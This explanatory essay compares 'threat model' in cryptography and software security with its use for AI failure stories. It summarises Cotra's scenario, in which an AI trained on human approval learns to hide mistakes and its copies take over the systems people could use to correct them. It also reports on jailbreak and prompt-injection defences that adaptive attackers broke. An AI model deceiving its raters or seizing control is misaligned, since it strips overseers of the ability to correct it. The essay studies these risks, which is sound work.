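# Two meanings of "threat model": in security engineering and in writing on AI risk

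## The phrase and the two jobs it does

"Threat model" is a term from computer security. In its usual narrow sense, it means a description of what an attacker wants, knows, and can and cannot do. Since about 2021, researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them) have also used the term for a step-by-step account of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Neither field uses the term strictly. Security engineers also use it for a checklist of dangers or a review of one product's design, and some alignment researchers use it in a way close to the narrow security sense.

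### Two specimens

A short example of each makes the difference plain. Here is a threat model for a messaging app:

> The attacker can read, change, delay and delete anything that passes over the network between two phones, but cannot get into either phone. The attacker wants the text of the messages.

And here is one for an AI system that learns from human approval:

> A company trains an AI system by having people rate its work, and the system gets better at winning good ratings. Sometimes the surest way to win one is to hide a mistake, so the training rewards that too. The company then sets thousands of copies to work on research and business that people can no longer follow in detail. The copies take over the computers and accounts people could have used to correct them, and people never regain control.

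Neither of these is a direct quotation, but both are close to published statements. *The Snowden Phone* (2018), a survey of secure messaging apps, assumes that an active attacker can put a machine between the app and its server and tamper with the traffic, but that the phones are free of malware. This distinction between a hostile network and trustworthy devices is older than the apps. Rescorla and Korver (2003) included it in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, which advises people who draft internet standards. In a passage quoted in Arkko's *Internet Threat Model* (2019), they assume that the machines at both ends have not been compromised and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between them. They trust the machines because defending a conversation is extraordinarily difficult when the attacker already controls one end of it.

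Working documents are longer than three sentences. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (2025), an informational document that the Internet Engineering Task Force published to accompany its protocol for encrypted group chats, again assumes an attacker who controls the whole network. The attacker may also have stolen various keys from a member's device, and the document explains what the attacker would gain from each theft.

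The approval story is a short version of a much longer one from July 2022, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. In it, a company called Magma trains a model, Alex, on human feedback across a wide range of tasks. Alex learns how its training works and that looking safe is rewarded. Magma deploys many copies to automate science, people lose track of what the copies are doing, and eventually seizing control becomes the best way for Alex to achieve whatever goals it has. Cotra calls this a "concrete story", but Zac Kenton, Rohin Shah and six colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, classified it as a threat model in *Threat Model Literature Review* (November 2022). They put it next to an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that a model trained on people's approval might withhold information or play down evidence of its errors. The hidden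 mistakes in the specimen come from that argument.

The two specimens have little in common except the label. The messaging one doesn't explain how the attacker got onto the network or what happens after the messages leak. The approval story is a sequence of events, and it leaves out most of what a security engineer would look for, since it doesn't specify what the AI system can and can't do. They need separate names. The messaging specimen is an attacker specification, a statement of an attacker's goals, knowledge and powers, against which someone claims that a system is secure. The other is a failure story, an account of the steps by which an AI system could come to cause serious harm.

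### The basic words

The internal Microsoft memo *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) is a good source for the security vocabulary. It defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system. A vulnerability is an unfortunate feature of the system that makes the threat possible. An attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit the vulnerability and bring the threat about.

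One of their examples is a bank server that takes instructions over a network. An eavesdropper records a message that debits an account and sends it again later. The threat is the second debit. The vulnerability is that the server cannot detect a repeated message. The attack is the recording and resending, and the attacker, called the adversary in many papers, is the eavesdropper.

"Malicious or otherwise" is easy to read past. Kohnfelder and Garg list data that faulty code has corrupted among their examples of tampering, so a threat in their sense needs no attacker at all. Other people in security use "threat" for the attacker in person, as Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, an introduction for newcomers, points out. The same guide keeps threats apart from risk. A threat is something that can go wrong; risk also takes in how likely it is and how much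 damage it would do. ("AI risk" is looser, and often just means the whole range of harms that AI might cause.)

A defence that works against accidents can fail against an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with Alice sending Bob a message. If the worry is noise on the line, Alice can append a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to see whether anything changed. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one to match. Alice now needs a code that depends on a secret key. The paper uses this contrast to separate AI safety, which deals with unintended harm, from AI security, which deals with deliberate attack, and it classes misaligned objectives as a safety problem. The approval story fits awkwardly there. It involves no malicious outsider, but the system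 hides mistakes from the people checking its work, which looks more like Eve's deliberate tampering than random noise.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it pursues aims they did not intend. Misuse is a person using an AI system to do harm. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) told a conference audience that all the speakers agreed on two kinds of AI risk, misuse and misalignment, and then argued for abandoning the distinction. These definitions vary between writers. Lin and colleagues use "misuse" more broadly, to include a user relying on a language model's wrong medical advice, where nobody means any harm.

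An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, as *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises it, the fifth step is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. The sixth is a separate claim, with its own probability, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

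### Where the phrase came from

Cryptographers were precisely describing attackers well before Microsoft had a written method for doing so. The best-known description is the Dolev-Yao attacker, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao set out in the early 1980s. This attacker is, roughly, someone who controls the network completely but cannot break the encryption. The model is still in regular use. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Morio and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Signal and WhatsApp against a Dolev-Yao attacker, though for Signal it also lets the attacker break one of the cryptographic building blocks.

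The phrase took on another meaning at Microsoft. In a memo dated 1 April 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg told every product team to adopt the "S.T.R.I.D.E. security threat model". The letters stand for six types of threat: spoofing a user's identity, tampering with data, repudiability (a user can deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. The model is a checklist for engineers to use when examining a design, and it doesn't specify an attacker's goals or powers. It is part of what people now call threat modelling, which means working out what can go wrong with a particular system and what to do about it.

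The 1999 memo marks the first documented method at Microsoft, but the idea itself has no clear starting date. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Adam Shostack, who was then in charge of the company's process, traces its documented methods to the memo but adds that people there had already modelled threats without a written method. Around the time of the memo, Shostack and Bruce Schneier were also writing about smart card security in terms of threat actors and the assets they might go after. The memo appeared in an internal journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. Books by Microsoft staff, beginning with *Writing Secure Code* in 2001, brought later versions of the method to the public.

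The phrase is much newer in alignment. On 14 February 2021 Rohin Shah, who had recently joined DeepMind, gave an online talk on why the field needed threat models. The abstract, in *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, describes a threat model as a story that leads from today's world to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. In the slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah split such a story into a development model (how powerful AI gets built) and a risk model (how it then leads to catastrophe), and said that nobody yet had compelling examples.

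Examples soon followed on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. Its editors keep a list of posts on the subject, *Threat Models (AI)*, and eight of the titles contain "threat model" or "threat models". The earliest is from March 2021, and six of the eight had appeared by the end of December 2022. Counting titles is a crude measure, but it agrees with other signs. For example, DeepMind's alignment team published enough on the topic in 2022 to fill a series of posts, Vika's *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022).

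The stories are older than the label. The LessWrong list includes Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", from March 2019, whose title refers only to failure. Academics have since applied the term retroactively too. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, uses "threat modelling", the engineers' word for a practice, for arguments about the future of humanity. Its examples range from a work Nick Bostrom published in 2014 to Cotra's story and Carlsmith's report.

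Even during those two years, usage in alignment was mixed. In *AI Neorealism* (December 2022), the researcher who posts as davidad prefers a "quasi-worst-case assumption" about the AI system to a list of every way things could fail, much as a cryptographer assumes a powerful opponent and then checks what still holds. Security has exceptions too, and not only at Microsoft. Said and colleagues define three attackers for their proofs, but they also have a "threat model for monitoring", in which they list the software they trust and assume that the app they are monitoring is buggy rather than malicious.

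### What each kind is for

A safety claim asserts that a system will not cause a stated harm under stated conditions. For the messaging app, the claim might be that nobody who controls the network, but neither phone, can read the messages. The attacker specification supplies the conditions, so a test can show the claim to be false. The claim fails if a skilled tester who is given control of the network can recover any message text. Getting the text by stealing a phone would not disprove it, because the claim does not cover stolen phones.

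*Threat Models over Space and Time* (2023) reports that Signal's designers allowed only for an eavesdropper. It describes how someone with brief access to a victim's computer could copy the desktop app's configuration files to another machine and pose as the victim there. Claims about eavesdroppers can still be true despite this attack, but their coverage is poor, meaning that the specification leaves out too much of what could actually go wrong.

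Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker, so careful researchers state the attacker and the result together. Said and colleagues list each security property of Signal and WhatsApp next to the threat model they checked it against. They prove that, with some named exceptions such as the prior theft of certain keys, two people who open a Signal conversation end up with a key the attacker doesn't know, even if the attacker controls the network and can steal users' setup keys. But a conversation does not reliably become safe again after an attacker steals a user's long-term identity key, because the attacker can use that key to open parallel sessions.

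Alignment researchers wanted failure stories for another purpose, to help them decide what to work on. Shah's abstract begins with the difficulty of choosing research topics in alignment and proposes judging a piece of research by how much less likely it makes the failure story. Kenton, Shah and their colleagues graded threat models for the same purpose. *Threat Model Literature Review* lists the difficulty of getting concrete research questions out of Carlsmith's report as one of its weaknesses, a criticism that would be odd to make of an attacker specification. The review credits Ngo's argument with describing a specific kind of system that people can run experiments on.

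People can misunderstand a threat model when they don't notice which meaning the speaker has in mind. The IETF document puts physical attacks on devices outside its threat model. To a security engineer, that means the protocol guarantees little or no protection against them. A reader used to threat models that describe how a failure might happen could easily misread it as a claim that such attacks are unlikely.

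It is harder to say whether a failure story can test a safety claim the way an attacker specification does. Suppose Magma, the imaginary company, claims that Alex will never take control away from people, and supports this by showing that Alex no longer hides mistakes from its raters. That blocks only one step in one story, and Cotra says the story is very unlikely to happen in its exact form. But she thinks a more realistic version would reach the same conclusion unless it changed one of three assumptions: that companies race ahead, that this kind of training keeps producing more powerful systems, and that safety efforts stay basic. If she is right, the story represents a large family of cases, most of which Magma has yet to address. Otherwise, Magma has dealt with one improbable sequence of events, which adds little support to its claim.

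## The attacker specification in cryptography, networks and machine learning

The attacker in the messaging example has a goal and some powers, but no limit on computing power. Read literally, this means almost no app would be secure, because the attacker could try every possible key until the messages became readable. A complete attacker specification has four parts. The goal is what counts as success, such as reading a message or getting an image classifier to mislabel a picture. Knowledge is what the attacker starts with, which usually includes the system's design but not the key. Powers are what the attacker can do to the system, such as altering its traffic, or feeding it inputs and watching the outputs. Resources are how much computing time, how many attempts and how much data the attacker has.

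Writers group these parts in different ways. In machine learning, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) divides them into what the attacker knows, what the attacker can alter, and what the attacker wants. Rescorla and Korver, writing for the designers of internet protocols, group information, computing capability and control of the system together as the attacker's resources. They use a threat model both to name the threats that concern the designers and to rule other threats explicitly out of scope, because nearly any system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. A claim of security against everyone would almost always be false, so a useful claim has to exclude some threats, and the specification shows readers which ones.

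### A game for encryption

Cryptographers turn the specification into a game with rules and a winner, because the obvious definitions of a secret message don't work. Designers want the ciphertext, the scrambled text that travels over the network, to add nothing to what the attacker already knew. Bellare and Rogaway's lecture-notes chapter *Symmetric Encryption* goes through several definitions that fail. Requiring only that the attacker can't find the key is too weak, since there may be ways to read messages without it. Requiring only that the attacker can't recover the whole message is also too weak. If an investor sends a broker a row of bits, one for each stock, with 1 for buy and 0 for sell, an attacker who works out only the first bit, or only the sum of the bits, has still learned something valuable. Requiring that the attacker have no idea what the message is would be too strong, because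 the attacker may already know that it is in English or begins with a standard header.

The standard way to make this precise is a game called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. (The plaintext is the message before encryption.) Garg (2026), in *Private-Key Cryptography*, a lecture for a Berkeley course, gives the game in five lines. In words, they come to this:

1. A referee, whom cryptographers call the challenger, generates a secret key and flips a coin.
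2. The attacker submits messages of any kind and gets back their encryptions under that key. When ready, the attacker names two messages of equal length.
3. The challenger encrypts the first message if the coin came up heads and the second if it came up tails, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker may submit more messages for encryption, including the two just named, and then guesses how the coin fell.
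5. The attacker wins if the guess is right.

The definition is strong because the attacker's goal is so small. An attacker who could read even one bit of an encrypted message could win by naming two messages that differ in that bit. So if no attacker with these powers can win, none can read any part of an encrypted message.

Attackers have managed in practice to get messages of their choice encrypted. Katz and Lindell, in the second edition of their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2014), give an example from 1942. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages stood for Midway Island, so they had the garrison there send an unencrypted report that it was short of fresh water. Japanese intelligence soon sent an encrypted message that AF was short of water.

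Suppose the scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, as an old-fashioned codebook does. At step 2 the attacker asks for the encryption of "buy " (padded with a space to match the length of "sell") and keeps the result. The attacker then names "buy " and "sell" as the two messages. If the challenge matches the stored ciphertext, the coin came up heads; otherwise it came up tails. The attacker wins every time without decrypting anything. Garg uses this argument to prove that no deterministic scheme can meet the definition.

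Bellare and Rogaway make the same point about a real method, electronic codebook mode, which splits a message into fixed-size blocks and encrypts each one separately. Their attacker always wins after a single request, even if the underlying cipher is excellent. In the broker's case, an eavesdropper who cannot read an order can still see that Tuesday's was the same as Monday's. Modern schemes avoid this by mixing in fresh randomness or a counter, so the same message encrypts differently each time.

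Whether a scheme counts as secure also depends on the attacker specified. Garg describes a deliberately contrived scheme that attaches a secret string to every ciphertext and fails only when asked to encrypt that string. An attacker who must name the two messages in advance, and then sees one ciphertext, has almost no chance of guessing the string, so the scheme is secure under this weaker specification. An attacker who can request encryptions before choosing the messages learns the string from the first reply and can then break the scheme. Cryptographers also define a stronger attacker, who can also have any ciphertext decrypted except the one in the challenge.

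The game also leaves some problems out. Bellare and Rogaway require the two messages to be the same length because ordinary encryption reveals length, and an attacker who could choose a long message and a short one would easily win. An app that encrypts "yes" and "no" without padding can therefore satisfy the definition and still reveal the answer. The chapter does not address how the two parties came to share a secret key, and it covers only privacy. Detecting forged messages requires a separate definition and game.

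### For every attacker in the class

Someone who guesses at random wins the game half the time, so what matters is how far an attacker can beat that. Bellare and Rogaway call the measure the attacker's advantage and scale it so that a pure guesser scores 0 and an attacker who always wins scores 1. The security claim then has this form:

> For every attacker A in the class: 2 × Pr[A wins] − 1 ≤ ε

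Here Pr[A wins] is the probability that A guesses the coin correctly, and ε is some very small number. Shoup's *Sequences of Games* (2004) gives the general version, in which the probability of some event in the game must be very close to a target, typically 1/2 or 0, for every efficient attacker. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. "Very close" means that the gap eventually becomes smaller than one divided by any polynomial in that parameter.

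One attacker who wins too often is enough to disprove a claim about "every attacker". Showing that many attackers fail does not prove the claim, because it also covers attackers that nobody has thought of yet.

The claim needs both a restricted class of attackers and a margin, as key search shows. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ of them finds the right one with probability 2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion, and otherwise guesses the coin, which gives an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁸. A billion machines, each making a billion guesses a second, would need about two weeks to make 2⁸⁰ guesses. So an attacker can beat guessing, but it may well be true that nobody who makes 2⁸⁰ guesses or fewer can beat it by more than a tiny margin. Encryption can reduce the advantage to exactly zero, even against unlimited computing power, but as Bellare and Rogaway point out,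 the key must then be as long as all the data it protects.

When cryptographers state results in actual numbers, they count the attacker's running time, the number of requests the attacker makes, and the total length of the messages in those requests. The running time includes the size of the attacker's program, so an enormous table of precomputed answers stored in the program counts toward it.

In separate lecture slides, Bellare gives a bound of this kind for counter mode, a common way of encrypting long messages with a block cipher (a keyed method of scrambling blocks of fixed size, such as AES):

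> advantage ≤ 2 × (best advantage against the block cipher) + σ² / 2ⁿ

Here σ is the number of blocks encrypted and n is the number of bits in a block, which is 128 for AES. After 2⁴⁰ blocks, about 18 terabytes, the second term is 2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸, or 2⁻⁴⁸ again. At 2⁶⁴ blocks it reaches 1, and the bound no longer guarantees any security. The slides give 2⁶⁴ as the number of blocks that AES can securely encrypt, but that number is better read as a limit to stay well below. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, the term reaches 1 after 2³² blocks, about 34 gigabytes, which a busy connection can carry in an afternoon.

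The first term measures how well an attacker can tell the block cipher from a truly random function. Nobody has proved that it is small, but cryptographers believe it is for AES because decades of attempts have found no effective way to tell the two apart. Most security proofs likewise show that any successful attacker could be used to solve some mathematical problem, and then rely on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that no efficient method solves that problem.

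Shoup's first worked example is ElGamal encryption, which hides a message by multiplying it by a mask. The mask is gˣʸ, where x and y are secret but gˣ and gʸ are public. Game 0 is the real game. Game 1 is identical except that the challenger uses a random mask, so the ciphertext carries no information about the message and every attacker wins exactly half the time. If some attacker does noticeably better in Game 0, anyone can tell gˣʸ from a random value by running that attacker and seeing how often it wins. Telling the two apart is the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, which cryptographers assume to be hard in suitable settings. Shoup shows that the attacker's excess over one half exactly equals the success of some efficient method against that problem, so the claim about "every attacker" holds if the assumption does.

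### An attacker on the network

Most protocol designers work from a prose description of the attacker. For internet standards, that description is in Rescorla and Korver's guidelines, RFC 3552. RFC 3552 assumes that the machines at both ends can be trusted and that the attacker controls the network between them. The attacker can read, remove or change any packet, or insert a forged one, without anyone noticing. A forged packet can appear to come from a machine that the recipient trusts. A designer who accepts this can't treat a sender's address as evidence of who sent something, however secure the real sender's machine may be.

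They also describe weaker attackers and sort attacks by the powers each one needs. A passive attacker only reads network traffic, which is enough to pick up a password sent unencrypted. An active attacker writes to the network, and some active attackers are "blind": they can send forged packets but can't see the replies. To replay a message, as the eavesdropper in the bank example did, an attacker only has to record and resend it, not understand it. This grading is useful because a protocol that fails against someone who only listens is much weaker than one that fails only against someone who controls the whole network.

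This specification includes no probabilities and no figure for the attacker's computing power, which come from the underlying cryptography. A protocol designer can reason about stolen, altered and repeated packets, and rely on a definition such as the IND-CPA game for what the attacker can learn from encrypted ones.

The assumption that endpoints are honest has held up less well than the rest. Arkko and Farrell (2021) proposed additions to RFC 3552 because it is often necessary to protect people from endpoints that are compromised, malicious, or have interests of their own. The company running the server at the other end of a connection may want the user's data as much as any eavesdropper does. A companion draft on the background and principles, *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, expired in August 2021. The 2003 assumption was a decision about scope, so infected phones and companies that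 want users' data don't make it false, but they do make claims that depend on it less useful to those users.

### Attackers on machine-learning models

In *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) adopt the same idea from security, that a system is secure only relative to the attacker goals and capabilities its designers set out to resist. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper.) They classify attackers on a trained model partly by what the attackers know. A white-box attacker has some knowledge of the model's internals or its training data, and may know all of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. For example, an insider with a copy of a network intrusion detection model is a stronger attacker than an eavesdropper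 who has only recordings of the traffic.

For image classifiers, researchers have a specification about as crisp as anything in cryptography. The attacker takes a picture that the classifier labels correctly and alters it slightly to get a wrong label. Each pixel has three colour values, commonly stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each value by at most 8. With the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule is:

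> |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every colour value i

where x is the original picture and x′ the altered one. Changes of that size are hard for a person to see. A safety claim might then be that a classifier labels 60% of a set of test pictures correctly whatever a white-box attacker does to them within the bound.

The attacker can choose from a huge number of permitted changes. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, are 32 pixels square and so have 3,072 colour values. With up to 17 permitted settings for each value, a single picture has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, too many to test. Researchers therefore attack the classifier as well as they can and report how many pictures it still labels correctly. That figure is only an upper limit on the true one, because a better attack could lower it. Some "certified" defences come with a proof that no permitted change alters the label of a given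 picture, but most published defences have had no such proof.

The pixel rule is an imperfect proxy for "looks the same to a person". Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many of its pixel values by far more than 8, so the rotated picture is outside the specification even though a person would still recognize what it shows. A sticker on a road sign is also outside the specification.

More recent specifications have more parts because a model passes through more hands. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, describe an attacker by seven characteristics, which one can write as a tuple:

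> (role, objective, capability, optimization, model knowledge, interaction, data knowledge)

The role is the attacker's place in the pipeline, such as supplying training data or using the finished model as a client. The objective is one of nine, including corrupting the training and copying the model. Capability is whether the attacker follows the rules while trying to learn more than intended, or breaks them. Optimization is whether the attacker adapts to the defence. Model knowledge ranges from none to white-box, and interaction ranges from no queries to unlimited queries. Data knowledge ranges from no access to the training data up to full overlap with it.

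Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. On this scheme, the weakest attacker who can attempt it is a client who follows the rules, doesn't adapt, sees only the model's final answers, asks a single question and holds no data that overlaps with the training set. Any capability beyond these makes the attack more effective.

The tuple describes one attacker, but Duddu and colleagues study what happens when two cooperate. In one experiment, an attacker tried to tell whether 45% or 55% of the faces used to train a model were men's. Working alone on a collection of celebrity photographs, the attacker was right 70% of the time. With help from a second attacker who had copied the model, the attacker was right 98% or 99% of the time, depending on how the copy was built. When the choice was between 47.5% and 52.5%, accuracy rose from 55%,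 little better than chance, to at least 96.5%. A company that checked its model against each attacker separately would have badly underestimated what the two could do together.

### Defences that failed on their own terms

Because a specification defines the attacker in advance, other researchers can test a published defence by attacking it within the specified limits. They have done this many times in machine learning, and most of the defences have fallen short of their claims.

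Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a single conference had accepted that year. All nine claimed to protect image classifiers against white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven had looked strong because they misled the usual attacks, although harmful changes to the pictures could still be found. Keeping to the threat model stated in each paper, the researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part. Four of the seven labelled none of the attacked pictures correctly, and the others managed 5%, 9% and 55%. One of the other two defences, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures, still labelled 47% correctly on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 bound.

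The study is convincing because the researchers kept to the stated threat models. If they had allowed larger changes to each pixel, the defenders could have replied that they had never claimed to resist those. Because the attacks stayed within the same bound and assumed the same knowledge, the defenders could only withdraw or narrow their claims.

By 2020 researchers proposing new defences knew about this problem, and the better papers included "adaptive" attacks, which the researchers had designed specifically against their own defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen such defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them. The defences' developers had specified the right sort of attacker and tested against it, but not hard enough. The person trying to break a defence usually wants it to survive, and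 may be tempted to stop after a few attempts have failed.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else). Some of the defences added wording to the model's instructions, some retrained the model, some filtered inputs or outputs, and some relied on a secret that the attacker wasn't supposed to know. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but in the re-test attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers also ran a contest with prize money and about 500 participants, who got past every defence in it.

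Those results are from 2025 and cover only twelve defences, but the weakness in how those defences had been tested is more general. Many of the original evaluations used a fixed list of old attack prompts, or automated attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. An image defence is tested against a stated maximum change to the image, whereas someone attacking a language model can usually type anything. The attacker is then limited only by how many tries they get and how much of the system they can see. An evaluation that only reuses old prompts adds a limit that real attackers don't have to follow. If a paper doesn't state that limit, readers will take its claim to be much broader than the test.

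### Attacks from outside

In all of these studies, the claim was false by its own standard. A claim can also be true but have poor coverage, as with Signal's desktop app, because the attacker does something the specification doesn't include.

The classic case is timing. Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, showed that the time a device spends on an operation with its secret key can depend on the key. An attacker who measures those times may be able to recover the key without solving the hard mathematical problem that protects it. One of Kocher's targets, RSA, was then and still is among the best-studied methods in cryptography. Cryptographers call such a leak a side channel. Other side channels include power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical* (2003), recovered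 private keys from a web server across a local network, so the attacker didn't need physical access to the machine.

The gap is visible in Bellare and Rogaway's definition of the encryption game, where the attacker sends a request and receives the answer in a single step. By convention every request takes one unit of time, and the attacker sees nothing of the computation inside, so the attacker can't learn anything from how long an answer takes. This is a sensible simplification for studying the mathematics of a scheme, and proofs that use it are still correct, but they don't cover a chip that takes slightly longer with some keys than with others.

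Once people know about a timing side channel, they can write software whose running time doesn't depend on the key, or change the specification so that the attacker can measure running time. Neither helps with side channels that haven't been discovered yet. A specification can't list what its writers haven't thought of, and security engineers carry out design reviews partly to look for such omissions in a particular product.

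### Attackers unlike the real ones

A specification may also describe an attacker that hardly anyone will face. Grosse and colleagues checked how common this is in machine learning. They listed the access needed for each of the six attacks that researchers study most, then asked people who build AI systems for a living 43 questions about who can access their training data, models and model outputs. They received 271 responses.

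All six attacks were relevant to some systems in use, but the research papers often assumed that attackers had too much access. Papers on corrupting training data tended to assume that outsiders could alter a much larger share of it than companies allow. Papers on copying a model, or finding inputs that fool it, tended to assume far more queries than an outsider would get. Companies mostly either let people query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access. The volunteers who answered the questions were recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so they may not be typical of the industry. The questions also focused on what outsiders can access, and Grosse and colleagues warn that there may be more opportunities for attack in practice.

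A specification that gives the attacker too much power errs on the safe side when used to design a defence, but can exaggerate the danger when used to support a warning. A system that withstands an attacker who controls a fifth of its training data also withstands one who controls a hundredth, although the owner may have paid for unnecessary protection. But a paper showing that an attacker with a fifth of the data can ruin a model is little evidence of the risk to a company where outsiders can touch only a hundredth.

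The rule that pixel changes must be too small to see restricts the attacker too much. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would have to obey it and found few convincing ones. Somebody trying to get a banned picture past a filter, for example, doesn't care if it looks a little odd. A paper that adopts this rule can also give the attacker too much access to the model, and the two mistakes don't cancel out.

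### When the assumption is false

In the remaining kind of failure, the specification is right and the proof is correct, but the problem assumed to be hard turns out to be easier than people believed. Every security proof like ElGamal's openly allows for this possibility.

On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their tests of unreleased models had independently found weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures internet traffic (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the methods have. They don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods based on different mathematics, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are still moving their own systems to the newer methods by the first half of 2027, instead of over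 several years as they had planned.

The companies are withholding their methods and named no algorithms, so outsiders can't yet say which assumption has failed or how badly. A false hardness assumption would appear as a flaw in the mathematics rather than the software. If the companies found such a flaw, any security claim resting on the assumption was false when it was first made, because "every efficient attacker" had always included one who knew this mathematics, even though no such attacker was yet known.

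Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) had given more detail about two smaller results. The first was an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The second was a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Neither affects systems in use. The second result does not change the term for full AES in the counter-mode bound, although that term has always rested on confidence rather than proof.

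Some mathematicians had long complained that the language of proof hides this kind of dependence. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. One of their examples is OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption that Bellare and Rogaway published with a proof in 1994. In 2001 Shoup found that the proof did not establish the level of security people thought it did. Others soon repaired it for RSA, but OAEP had been in circulation as a "provably secure" method for seven years without a valid proof of the security its users expected.

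They also ask how much security a loose proof guarantees. Such a proof may turn an attacker with advantage ε into an algorithm that solves the underlying problem with an advantage of only ε divided by, say, 2⁴⁰. If cryptographers are confident that no algorithm can solve the problem with an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁸, the proof guarantees only that ε is at most 2⁻⁸, or one in 256. That guarantee is too weak for a bank, even though the theorem is true and is worded just like one that gives real protection.

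Katz and Lindell answer this sort of criticism in their textbook. They agree that a proof of security doesn't make a system secure in the real world, because the definition may not match the real attacker and the assumption may be false. But they see a strength in this, because anyone who wants to break a scheme with a correct proof has to attack either the definition or the assumption. Defenders therefore know where to look, whereas without a proof an attack might come from anywhere in the design. Kocher's timing attack exploited a gap in the definition, and the December weaknesses appear to be in an assumption.

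That seems right as advice to cryptographers, and it explains why they kept writing proofs after OAEP. It is less useful to a customer who reads "provably secure" on a product page and takes it to mean "secure". Computers can now check proofs line by line, which should make errors like the one in OAEP rarer, but they don't settle whether the theorem was the right one to prove. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, points out that a machine-checked proof is still highly sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert.

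## Threat modelling as a working practice in software security

People who build software such as a booking site or a payroll system have to work out what could go wrong with it, even though there is usually no theorem to check. In many software companies, "threat model" means the record of that work.

### Which attackers, or which attacks?

In the 2008 paper on Microsoft's methods, Shostack listed the ways people used the term and declined to say which was right. People used "threat" to mean both attackers and dangers. They asked "What's your threat model?" when they wanted a requirement, meaning what the product has to withstand, and "Can I see your threat model analysis?" when they wanted to review a design. On a Microsoft blog the year before, Shostack had explained more simply that some communities use the phrase to ask which attackers you are trying to stop, while Microsoft used it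 to ask which attacks.

In slides from 2008, Shostack calls the requirements kind "IETF" threat modelling, after the internet standards body, and associates it with experts at an early stage of a project. Microsoft's kind came later in a project, when there was a design to analyze, and involved every engineer. The messaging app's attacker specification sets a requirement by defining which attackers the app must withstand. To find out whether the backup feature leaks messages, engineers have to examine the feature itself.

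A design analysis can start from the assets worth protecting, the likely attackers, or the software itself. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, a column for developers, Shostack compares these starting points to ways of worrying about a house. You can list the jewellery and family photographs, think about burglars, or walk round looking for a big window and an easily climbed tree.

Microsoft chose to start from the design of the software. Starting from assets had stumped teams that worked on a single component, since only a security expert could say what assets a graphics library has. Shostack wrote that starting from attackers works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine and weapons that take years to develop, but less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. A widely sold product may also face different attackers in different places. The standard advice to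 "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, and Shostack would show security experts how this felt by asking them to think like a professional chef. The engineers were reluctant to admit their confusion because the advice made the skill sound natural.

### A dentist's booking site

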